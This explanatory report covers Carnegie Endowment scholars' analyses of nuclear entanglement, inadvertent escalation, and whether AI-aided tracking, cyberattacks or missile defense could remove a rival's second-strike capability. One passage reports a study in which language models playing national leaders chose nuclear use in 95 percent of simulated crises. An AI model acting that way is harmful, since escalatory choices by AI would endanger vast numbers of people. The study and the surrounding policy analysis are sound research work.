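# Carnegie's nuclear policy scholars on AI, entanglement and escalation risk

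## Carnegie's two groups of scholars and the nuclear ideas they use

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a foreign-policy think tank based in Washington, with centers in several other parts of the world. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded it in 1910. Two groups of its scholars work on technologies that could do harm on a very large scale. The first studies nuclear weapons, and for about a decade some of its members have argued that new non-nuclear technology could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. The second studies how governments should regulate artificial intelligence and how AI affects the rivalry between the United States and China. Because AI now has military as well as commercial uses, the two groups increasingly write about the same subject.

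Carnegie "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues," so its scholars don't have to agree with one another. It attaches this notice to its publications, including the announcement that Avril Haines, a former US Director of National Intelligence, would become its president on September 28, 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Any views on AI and nuclear war therefore belong to individual scholars rather than to Carnegie, so it matters who those scholars are.

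### Who works where

James Acton co-directs the Nuclear Policy Program with Toby Dalton. Acton trained as a theoretical physicist and is writing a book on how advanced non-nuclear weapons could cause nuclear escalation, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *James M. Acton* profile. Ankit Panda, a senior fellow in the program, works on nuclear strategy and North Korea, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Ankit Panda* profile also lists "artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons" as a current subject. He chairs a working group on AI and nuclear command systems at the Institute for Security and Technology, according to the institute's *Ankit Panda* page. Tong Zhao, another senior fellow, works in both the nuclear program and Carnegie China, the endowment's East Asia center. He used to be based in Beijing and is now in Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Tong Zhao* profile, which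 lists missile defense and hypersonic weapons among his subjects but not AI.

More than one Carnegie program works on AI. The largest share of the work is in the Technology and International Affairs Program, which Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson co-direct and which also covers cybersecurity, biotechnology and the information environment. Its staff list, on the Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program* page, includes two people who write on AI and national security. Sam Winter-Levy is a senior fellow who specializes in the geopolitics of AI. Nikita Lalwani is a nonresident scholar who works mainly at a law firm and previously handled semiconductors, AI and export controls at the White House National Security Council under President Biden, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nikita Lalwani* profile.

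Carnegie's work on Chinese AI spans two programs. Matt Sheehan of the Asia Program and Scott Singer of the technology program jointly run the *China AI Initiative*, which draws on Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. Singer was also lead writer of a report on how California should regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. That report appears under a third program, *Carnegie California*, which also surveys Californians on their attitudes to AI.

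Holden Karnofsky was based at Carnegie California. He is a philanthropist who co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. When he arrived in April 2024, he set out a plan in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* to study which AI capabilities might raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to catch early signs of them, and what protective measures they call for. He has since left, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page says he works at the AI company Anthropic on its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Holden Karnofsky* profile discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Of all the people named here, Karnofsky had the role most directly concerned with AI catastrophe, but because he has left, his work is better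 evidence of what Carnegie has hosted than of what its current staff think.

The nuclear and technology programs are separated more by staff and subject than by management. Corey Hinderstein, a vice president, oversees both, and Ariel Levite holds a post in both.

The two programs' stated missions differ in kind. The nuclear program "works to reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe," according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Policy* page, so any technology, including AI, matters to it to the extent that it makes that single outcome more or less likely. The technology program starts from the technologies and aims to steer them toward "helping, not hindering, international security and human well-being." That mission includes benefits as well as harms unrelated to war. A shorter statement on Carnegie's *AI x Geopolitics and International Security* page mentions "large-scale risks" and a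 "break-neck race toward advanced AI," and its *Artificial Intelligence* page gives the work a horizon of two to ten years.

None of these statements mentions human extinction or AI systems that escape their operators' control. AI doesn't appear in the titles of the nuclear program's five listed projects either, though it would clearly fit in one of them, "Entanglement." Mission statements show where each group starts, but they are weak evidence of what it believes, because organizations write them for donors and visitors.

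The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which has paid for much of the work on entanglement, is a grantmaking foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment. Andrew Carnegie set it up in 1911, and it became the Andrew Carnegie Foundation in June 2026, partly because its old name confused people (Ford, 2026, *What Would Andrew Carnegie Think?*). In 2015 the foundation chose six winners from nearly 50 teams that wanted to study new technology and nuclear risk, including the endowment for a project called "Escalation through Entanglement" (Ford, 2015, *Six Nuclear Security Programs Win Major Grants*). Acton (2018) later used the same title for an article in *International Security*. A second grant, of $450,000 over two years, went to a team that included Acton and Zhao for work on cyber threats to nuclear command systems (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). The endowment is not among the seven recipients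 of the foundation's more recent round of grants on emerging technology, including AI (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*).

### Deterrence and the forces behind it

The nuclear scholars share a vocabulary that is older than their interest in AI, and their arguments about AI make little sense without it.

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by threatening a response that would do it more harm than the attack could do it good. The state must be able to carry out the threat, and the adversary must believe that it would, which is often harder to achieve. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, give the example of Ukraine, which has kept fighting for the territories Russia annexed, and even seized some Russian land, despite Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats. A nuclear threat is most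 obviously credible when a state's survival is at stake. Besides deterring attacks on itself, the United States wants its arsenal to reassure more than thirty allies that it would defend them and, if deterrence fails, to limit the damage that it and they would suffer.

A threat of nuclear retaliation depends on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can gain by striking first, because the other's retaliation would ruin the attacker.

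Some arithmetic shows why such a capability is hard to take away. Acton and Panda note that planners generally assign two warheads to each missile silo they want to destroy. If, for illustration, each warhead has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying the silo, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent. An attack on 300 silos would then use 600 warheads, a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States deploys, and would still leave about 12 missiles intact on average. The attacker would also have to find the missiles carried on trucks and submarines. The defender could respond by building more silos, each of which would require two more attacking warheads.

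American strategists disagree about whether the United States can limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. US war plans include the option of striking first at an adversary's nuclear forces, command systems and leaders to reduce that damage. Strikes on nuclear forces are called counterforce. Supporters of this approach argue that the United States needs more weapons because China's arsenal is growing. The Pentagon put it in the low 600s of warheads in 2024 and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Critics reply that no realistic number of US weapons would spare the country catastrophic damage, and that China and Russia will always build enough to ensure that.

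Acton and Panda decline to settle the dispute in their paper. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for more than eighty years, so there is little evidence to settle it with. They do argue that a US buildup would almost certainly set off a three-way arms race and yield no real gain. Acton has taken a side elsewhere. The Nuclear Security Working Group lists an article he wrote with Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, subtitled "Why America Doesn't Need More Missiles." The dispute matters for AI because, if a rival's forces really are out of reach, better tools for finding them change less than one might fear.

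Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. It includes early-warning satellites and radars, communication satellites, ground transmitters and command aircraft. Acton usually writes C3I, which adds intelligence and also covers conventional operations. An attack on NC3 can threaten a second-strike capability without destroying any warheads, because a submarine that survives but never receives its orders adds little to deterrence.

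In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) wrote that cost-cutting after the Cold War reduced the American system's redundancy, and that the system has come to rely more on satellites and links that also serve conventional forces. This mixing of nuclear and conventional is part of what he means by entanglement. He found too little public information to say whether Russian and Chinese systems had lost redundancy in the same way.

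### How a war escalates without anyone planning it

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressure to use nuclear weapons first. It depends on what leaders believe about their forces as much as on the forces themselves. A government that thinks its missiles will survive can wait, check its information and negotiate, but one that thinks it is about to lose them has a reason to fire while it still can, even if it never wanted a nuclear war and does not expect to win one.

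Launch policy affects how strong that pressure is. A state may plan to ride out an attack and then retaliate, or it may plan to launch when warned that missiles are on the way, which strategists call launch under attack. A state with the second plan depends heavily on its warning system. Acton judged in 2019 that China seemed to be considering launch under attack, at least for use in a crisis. If China did adopt it, he argued, US strikes on Chinese early-warning radars or satellites could make Beijing fear that it would lose its nuclear forces unless it used them, even if the strikes had a purely conventional purpose.

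In *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), Acton, Zhao and Li Bin, then their colleague at Carnegie, compared the three largest nuclear powers' fears of being disarmed. They reported that China and Russia worried about losing their deterrents even to non-nuclear weapons, with US missile defenses intercepting any missiles that survived. The United States had no comparable worry at the time. By 2026 the gap looked narrower. Acton and Panda wrote that technological developments may also threaten the survivability of US nuclear forces, and even more so that of their command systems.

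Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate acts whose nuclear consequences the actor did not intend. The idea goes back at least to Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, which the Atlantic Council (2021), another Washington think tank, ranks among the most important works on nuclear entanglement.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a country's deliberate actions cause an escalation it didn't intend. For example, in a conventional war between the United States and China, the US Navy might set out to sink Chinese attack submarines because they threaten its ships. Acton and colleagues note that an adversary may have no way of knowing whether such a hunt targets its attack submarines, the ones that carry its nuclear missiles, or both. If Beijing concluded that its nuclear deterrent was in danger, it might ready its land-based missiles or, in the worst case, fire them, even though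 nobody in Washington wanted a nuclear crisis.

In an accidental launch, by contrast, nobody with the authority to fire decides to do so. A technical fault might launch the missile, for example. In a deliberate first strike, Washington would decide to use nuclear weapons against China. Escalation is "inadvertent" when the side whose actions started it did not mean to cause it, even if the other side's eventual decision to fire is entirely deliberate.

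The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better locks and safer hardware reduce accidents, and a secure second-strike capability discourages deliberate attack. Neither does much to stop a naval commander from unintentionally causing escalation while following a sensible conventional plan. To reduce that risk, Acton and colleagues recommend first that political and military leaders learn how an adversary might misread their operations, and then that they account for such misreadings when writing war plans and buying equipment.

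Acton and colleagues acknowledged that experts and officials in China and Russia generally did not think the danger was serious. They argued that this adds to the danger, because leaders who dismiss the risk take fewer precautions in peacetime and are readier to assume the worst about ambiguous events in war. The reasoning is plausible, but it does not establish how large the risk is. No conventional war has yet turned nuclear in this way, so past cases cannot settle the question.

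AI could be a new cause of nuclear war if it made forces easier to find, command systems easier to attack or an adversary's intentions harder to read. It could also be a danger in its own right, with or without nuclear weapons, if a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in every field, acted against the wishes of the people who built it. The nuclear program's mission leads naturally to the first concern, and Karnofsky's brief at Carnegie allowed for the second. It remains to be seen whether the scholars themselves treat AI as a cause of nuclear war, a separate danger, or both.

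## How a conventional war could turn nuclear, and where AI enters

Acton's case that a conventional war could turn nuclear does not depend on AI. He made it most fully in his 2018 article "Escalation through Entanglement." Entanglement refers to the ways nuclear and non-nuclear forces, and the systems that serve them, are mixed or exposed to each other. In *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (2019), Acton traces the word to the political scientist John Steinbruner. Steinbruner pointed out in 2000 that a war in Central Europe would take place close to Russia's early-warning radars, so even a minor conflict could reach them.

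### Acton's premises

Acton wrote in 2018 that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten parts of NC3 that are in space or far from any likely battlefield. A year later he reported that Russia and China were developing weapons to strike the most important warning and communication satellites, which fly in very high orbits. The Carnegie Endowment's 2017 volume *Entanglement* assessed that Russia had very little ability to strike US strategic sites with conventional weapons, but that it could hit selected radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska.

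A country at war also needs a conventional reason to attack these systems. It has one when they are dual-use, meaning that a satellite, radar or communications link serves both nuclear and conventional operations. Acton and colleagues pointed out that the United States openly acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars can detect a nuclear attack and trigger defenses against conventional missiles. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack satellites, so the US military might bomb those radars to protect its own satellites.

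Acton uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike that is meant to weaken the other side's conventional operations but also damages its nuclear command system. Geography can make such strikes more tempting. The United States and its NATO allies keep few forces in the Baltic states and plan to reinforce them quickly if Russia invades. Acton therefore expected that the United States would probably strike targets deep inside Russia, including command systems, to buy time for the reinforcements.

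The last premise is that the victim may respond with nuclear moves, which include steps short of a nuclear explosion. A government might send mobile missiles out of their bases, put bombers on alert or issue a nuclear threat, and any of these could convince the other side that worse is coming. This premise is the hardest to support because analysts can observe weapons and study doctrine, but they can only guess how a president would react to losing a warning satellite.

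### Three mechanisms of escalation

Acton gives three reasons why the reaction might be nuclear.

Crisis instability is the pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them. US conventional operations could create it through the ambiguous submarine hunt, and Acton and colleagues described other ways. Beijing or Moscow could mistake a strike on a dual-use radar for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. The United States could also accidentally hit nuclear forces, for example by bombing nuclear missiles that look like conventional ones.

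Russia might first respond by dispersing its missiles or making threats. If the United States destroyed Russia's early-warning satellites, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice if its ground radars then detected an attack or were destroyed. In extreme circumstances, it might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge. But even if China kept it, the United States could mistake the dispersal of Chinese missiles for preparation to fire them.

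Misinterpreted warning occurs when China or Russia attacks a dual-use American system for conventional reasons and Washington wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is about to follow. It can happen even if neither side fears being disarmed.

The damage-limitation window can cause escalation even if Washington expects no nuclear attack soon. The counterforce strikes in US war plans would have to hit mobile missiles, and finding them requires very good sensors and communications. If an adversary starts destroying those sensors and communications, US leaders may fear that they must act now or permanently lose the chance to carry out these strikes.

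### A strike on a warning satellite

Suppose Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and US defenses are shooting many of them down. American early-warning satellites detect the launches and help trigger those defenses, so Russia attacks some of the satellites to get more missiles through. A Russian commander would see this as an ordinary military decision, much like bombing an air-defense radar before sending in aircraft.

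Officials in Washington see that they have lost some of their ability to detect nuclear launches against the United States, because the same satellites watch for those too. Russia may want to hit more targets in Europe, or it may be preparing a nuclear attack, and the loss of the satellites fits both explanations. Officials who wrongly believe that a nuclear attack is coming have made the error called misinterpreted warning. If they correctly believe that Russia's aim is conventional, they may still worry about tracking Russian nuclear missiles later in the war, which is the pressure of the damage-limitation window.

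Washington might then bomb Russia's antisatellite weapons, perhaps deeper inside Russia than it had struck before, and threaten nuclear retaliation. It had already made a general threat of this kind in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy. Moscow could then fear for its own nuclear forces and disperse its mobile missiles, which would seem to confirm Washington's suspicion. The escalation would be inadvertent even though each government had acted deliberately.

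An attack on a radar could have the same effect, though in 2019 an adversary fighting a conventional war had reason to attack only a few American radars. Acton thought only one of the large US missile-warning radars, at Fylingdales in the United Kingdom, was likely to play a significant role against conventional missiles. He argued that if countries built longer-range conventional missiles, more radars would take on that role and become worth attacking.

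### Not knowing which weapons are nuclear

A country can also misjudge which weapons are nuclear. Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* (2020) examines cases in which a state cannot tell before launch whether an adversary's missile or aircraft carries a nuclear warhead. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and every Chinese, Russian and American aircraft with a nuclear mission can also fly conventional ones.

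In a false negative, a state takes a nuclear weapon for a conventional one. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent Cuba about eighty coastal-defense cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. US intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them to be conventional, so the American military planned to invade the island without knowing that they were nuclear. In a false positive, a state takes a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, or sees a nuclear deployment that isn't happening. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was moving nuclear warheads to Egypt. That belief helped to cause a US nuclear alert, which may have prompted the Soviet Union to start its own.

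Earlier debate had mostly concerned missiles already in flight. Acton argued that confusion before launch could be more dangerous because it can last much longer, giving leaders time to act on a mistake. It can also affect any nuclear-armed state, whereas in 2020 only the United States and Russia could have fired back before an incoming missile landed. A commander who destroyed a battery of DF-26s, believing they were conventional, might unknowingly have attacked China's nuclear deterrent.

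### Would a state really misread the attack?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still doubt that Washington would misread the attack on its satellites. American officials know that the satellites help shoot down conventional missiles. During a conventional missile war, that would be the obvious reason for Russia to attack them, and a president would have a strong incentive to look for an explanation that did not lead to nuclear war.

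The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan gives this doubt some support. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He mentions the attack as a warning, but Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, which shows that a state can absorb such a strike without using its arsenal.

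Acton suspects that militaries and defense ministries have not widely recognized the problem, so a president's advisers might not give enough weight to the conventional explanation. His Cuban and Egyptian cases show that governments have misjudged nuclear deployments in real crises. The damage-limitation window can also cause escalation even without a misreading, because Washington could understand Russia's motive perfectly and still feel pressure to act.

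One objection to that last answer is that if the United States can't meaningfully limit the damage from a Russian or Chinese attack, it loses little when the window closes. Acton agrees that the United States lacks this capability. In a preface added after the article appeared, he wrote that it could not deprive China or Russia of a second-strike capability "today and for the foreseeable future." But the United States still plans for damage limitation, and political leaders may not understand how badly those plans would probably work, so they might be reluctant to give up the option.

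The Indian case is an imperfect test, because Acton has not studied how entangled the forces of India and Pakistan are. He concedes that it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to estimate how likely warhead ambiguity is to cause escalation. He argues for acting because the harm could include tens or even hundreds of millions of deaths.

### What Acton, Li and Zhao proposed

Acton and colleagues did not expect governments to separate nuclear systems from conventional ones, although that is the obvious remedy. Russia would struggle to afford it. China might prefer to keep its forces mixed, because an enemy that fears hitting nuclear missiles may hesitate to attack the conventional ones beside them. Entanglement can therefore deter attacks as well as make them more dangerous, and a government that values the deterrence has little reason to separate its forces.

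They put most of their hope in steps each country could take alone, such as building command systems that can survive more damage and commissioning studies, probably classified, of the risks and benefits of entanglement. Acton later suggested that a senior official, such as the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, take responsibility for the problem across the military.

They suggested that Washington and Moscow ban the testing and deployment of dedicated antisatellite weapons. They also wanted each side to notify the other before massing ships or aircraft that carry cruise missiles within range of the other's strategic targets. They proposed counting long-range hypersonic gliders under any treaty that replaced New START, the last agreement limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, but New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. They suggested that Washington and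 Beijing, which had less experience of arms control, share more information about hypersonic weapons and issue a joint statement on the risks of non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems.

To reduce warhead ambiguity, Acton proposed that the three countries declare which types of missile and aircraft are nuclear, conventional or both. He also wanted them to agree not to acquire intercontinental missiles whose warheads an adversary could not identify.

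### What the three scholars have published on AI

Acton says very little about AI in his work on entanglement. In 2018, he, Li and Zhao were most worried about antisatellite weapons, missile defenses, cyber weapons and accurate conventional munitions. In his 2019 essay, he looked ahead a decade or two and discussed hypersonic weapons, longer-range missiles and cyberattacks, but not AI. In their July 2026 paper, Acton and Panda mention AI in a single passage, where they warn that Chinese AI-aided surveillance might threaten, or at least appear to threaten, US nuclear forces, especially submarines. Even an apparent threat matters because crisis stability depends partly on what leaders believe.

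Panda, who also published an essay on AI in 2026, argues in *The New Nuclear Age* (2025) that the world has entered a third nuclear age in which several rivalries affect one another. According to the historian Christopher Harding's review in Engelsberg Ideas, *The wages of a nuclear war*, Panda finds that few experts inside or outside government want AI involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Panda thinks AI is more likely to add to the danger by making an enemy's weapons easier to track. If Kim Jong Un learned that South Korea or the United States was successfully tracking his missiles, he might feel that he had to use them or lose them, a case of crisis instability caused partly by AI.

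Zhao's participation in discussions of AI and nuclear weapons is easier to document than his views. On July 14, 2026, he sat on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War in Castel Gandolfo, Italy. The other panelists included Kimball and Jason Pruet of OpenAI. Kimball and the APLN, a network of nuclear policy specialists that includes Zhao, record that he took part, but neither reports what he said. The Institute for Security and Technology also lists him in a working group on global perspectives on AI and NC3.

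### AI in conventional weapons and warning systems

Other institutions have connected AI to entanglement more directly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, divides the subject into AI in nuclear command systems, AI's effect on the nuclear balance, and the "entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks." *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses much the same division and assesses AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons separately. Both therefore treat AI in a conventional weapon as a possible nuclear danger even if no nuclear system uses AI.

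Acton's examples suggest how AI could contribute to escalation, although he has not made this argument himself. An AI targeting system might classify a nuclear-armed DF-26 as conventional, the mistake US intelligence made in Cuba, and repeat the error across many missiles before anyone noticed. It might also rank a dual-use radar as a valuable conventional target without accounting for its nuclear role. If the attacked country's warning system used AI to interpret the loss of a satellite, that AI would have no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, because none has ever happened.

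Kimball worries most about the people who use such systems. He argues that AI will leave less time for human judgment, and that commanders may receive algorithm-generated lists of options that omit more creative solutions. Leaders under stress may also trust a machine's analysis over their own, a tendency called automation bias.

Some writers think the fear of AI in nuclear command is exaggerated, or at least misdirected. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that researchers and policymakers fixate on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. It discusses a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The study only shows how models behave when they play national leaders, a role that Panda found few people want to give them.

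Even advocates of military AI tend to oppose reducing human involvement in launch decisions. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, says the risks probably outweigh the benefits. But he wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts might escalate. If that worked, it could help planners anticipate how an adversary would misread an operation, as Acton recommends.

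Panda's book also contains evidence against Kimball's worry about automation bias. According to Engelsberg Ideas, Panda cites simulations suggesting that people under pressure listen more to trusted human advisers than to computers. But a president may hear only a trusted general's summary of the computer's output. If the general relied on a faulty AI assessment, the president's preference for human advice would not help.

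### The 2024 statement on human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Christopher Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes the agreement as addressing a "killer robots" problem, in which leaders let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war.

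*AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, stresses that the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the use of AI elsewhere in NC3. The terms are also unsettled. SIPRI (2026) compared how China, India and the United States apply "meaningful control," "human judgement" and "human control," and had to rely partly on technical, media and industry reports because official positions were unclear.

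The statement does little about entanglement, as the satellite example shows. Suppose an AI system helped Russia choose which satellites to attack, and US officials received an assessment from another system that the attack was probably the start of a nuclear strike. The US president weighs that assessment and orders a nuclear response. The United States has kept its side of the agreement because a human made the decision, but the war has still turned nuclear because of a mistake. All three of Acton's mechanisms describe how people could choose badly, so a promise that people will make the decision cannot prevent them. The promise does rule out a machine that launches automatically when warning systems fail.

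Participants in the July 2026 assembly recognized part of this problem. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that they repeatedly discussed what human control can mean when AI affects the integrity of information. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that their Rome Declaration called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Such a treaty could cover the AI that advised the president, but it might not cover the AI that picked the satellites as targets, because that system would belong to Russia's conventional forces.

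The joint statement that Acton, Li and Zhao suggested to Washington and Beijing in 2018 would come closer, since it concerns the conventional attack itself, whether a person or an AI system chose the target. The two governments have not issued one, but AI gives them a new reason to talk. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was among the subjects planned for Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may be easier to reach than agreements on other nuclear questions.

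## Whether AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate

A promise that humans will decide on nuclear use does little to reassure a government that expects to lose its weapons before it can decide anything. Some writers think AI could put governments in that position. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could dominate its rivals completely. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of Carnegie's technology program, answered this claim in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They expanded on their answer in an interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on How AI Won't End Nuclear Deterrence*, which the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025 and published in March 2026.

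The Carnegie scholars expect nuclear deterrence to survive and to limit what any country can do with a lead in AI. The US economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get its way with either, largely because both have nuclear weapons. To escape that limit, a state would have to remove its rival's second-strike capability. It could try to destroy every weapon in a "splendid first strike," disable the rival's nuclear command, control, and communications so that no launch order gets through, or build missile defenses strong enough to stop the retaliation.

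### Finding every submarine and launcher

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies rely mainly on sound, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that submarines have so much trouble detecting one another that they sometimes collide.

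AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. Software could search data from sonar, from magnetic sensors that respond to steel hulls, and from satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's faint wake. Underwater drones could patrol for more signals. Winter-Levy doubts that this would make the oceans transparent. Most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and a worldwide sensor network would have to extend into waters where the other side could sabotage it. A navy could also create false targets by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could still face devastating retaliation.

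The Cold War shows that a nuclear power can be slow to fix a weakness in its most important forces. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy says, however, that this advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike.

AI looks more useful against missiles on trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training software. In most unclassified models, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. If AI shrank that area, the attacker would need far fewer warheads. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads,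 building decoys, transmitting less, or driving its launchers faster so that they could be anywhere in a larger area by the time a missile arrived.

Thomas MacDonald, a former fellow in Carnegie's nuclear program, found in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, that space-based radar was unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles because cheap or readily available countermeasures could defeat it. He later modeled how several kinds of sensor might work together. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk he gave while at Carnegie, he concluded that simple changes to how crews operate could easily protect launchers today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

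Li Bin (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, had been less reassuring about China's DF-31 missile. He doubted that a proposed US radar system could track it persistently, but he thought the missiles still might not survive because the US arsenal was so large. Hiding missiles protects them less when the attacker has warheads to spare. MacDonald's conclusion also covers only the near future, so it doesn't settle what much more capable AI might do.

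A hypothetical example shows how difficult a splendid first strike would be. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 98 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, and on average two launchers survive. The attacker would need about a 99.99 percent chance of finding each launcher to have a 99 percent chance of finding them all.

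Real errors probably wouldn't be independent, because one software fault or one new type of decoy could hide many launchers at once. Suppose the tracking system has a 90 percent chance of working perfectly and a 10 percent chance of meeting a decoy that makes it miss about one launcher in five. The average chance of finding a launcher is still 98 percent, and an average of two still survive. But the attacker has about a 90 percent chance of finding everything and a 10 percent chance of leaving roughly 20 launchers intact. Correlated errors therefore make a perfect strike more likely and a failed one much worse. The attacker also can't test its system against decoys that the defender is saving for a war, so it can't be sure the 90 percent figure is right.

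### Cutting leaders off from their weapons

The American NC3 system has more than 150 components. AI might help an attacker track command vehicles, target command aircraft or guide antisatellite weapons. It would help less against the deepest command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States, which lie at least 700 meters underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that every major nuclear power has hundreds or thousands of satellites. These totals are weaker evidence of resilience, because most of the satellites do other jobs and an attacker could concentrate on the few that watch for missile launches.

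They are least certain about cyberattacks. Nuclear networks almost certainly have weaknesses, and replacing analog equipment with digital systems could add more. But an attacker would need continuous access to the networks, which the defender might discover and treat as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could also test its malware only on a model of the target, built from incomplete knowledge. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might instead delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for the remaining weapons. A few hours of confusion could make the search for launchers easier, which is a reason to assess the ways of preventing retaliation in combination as well as separately.

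Even a successful attack on NC3 might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

### Shooting down the missiles that survive

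A missile defense for the United States would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. Govind Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the country has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If it fired four at each incoming missile, and their failures were independent, it would stop about 96 percent of the missiles it engaged, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 missiles.

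AI could improve missile defense by predicting trajectories better, helping to design lighter interceptors and learning to tell warheads from decoys. But it would need reliable data on the decoys to learn the difference, and rivals have strong reasons to hide that data. They could alter their missile tests to mislead the AI. They could also launch more missiles and decoys, and a decoy usually costs much less than an interceptor.

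Winter-Levy said in the interview that the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that one part of such a system, interceptors based in space, would require several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The interceptors would also need regular replacement as they fell out of orbit, and Russia and China could easily field highly effective countermeasures. Even if a defense stopped every missile, a rival could still deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, such as by smuggling in bombs or using Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

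### How close to perfect a strike must be

These obstacles protect deterrence best if an attacker needs near-certain success, as most academic specialists think it does. In their view, destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would gain the United States little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the country. Even a strike that destroyed 95 percent of China's 2024 arsenal would have left about 30 warheads.

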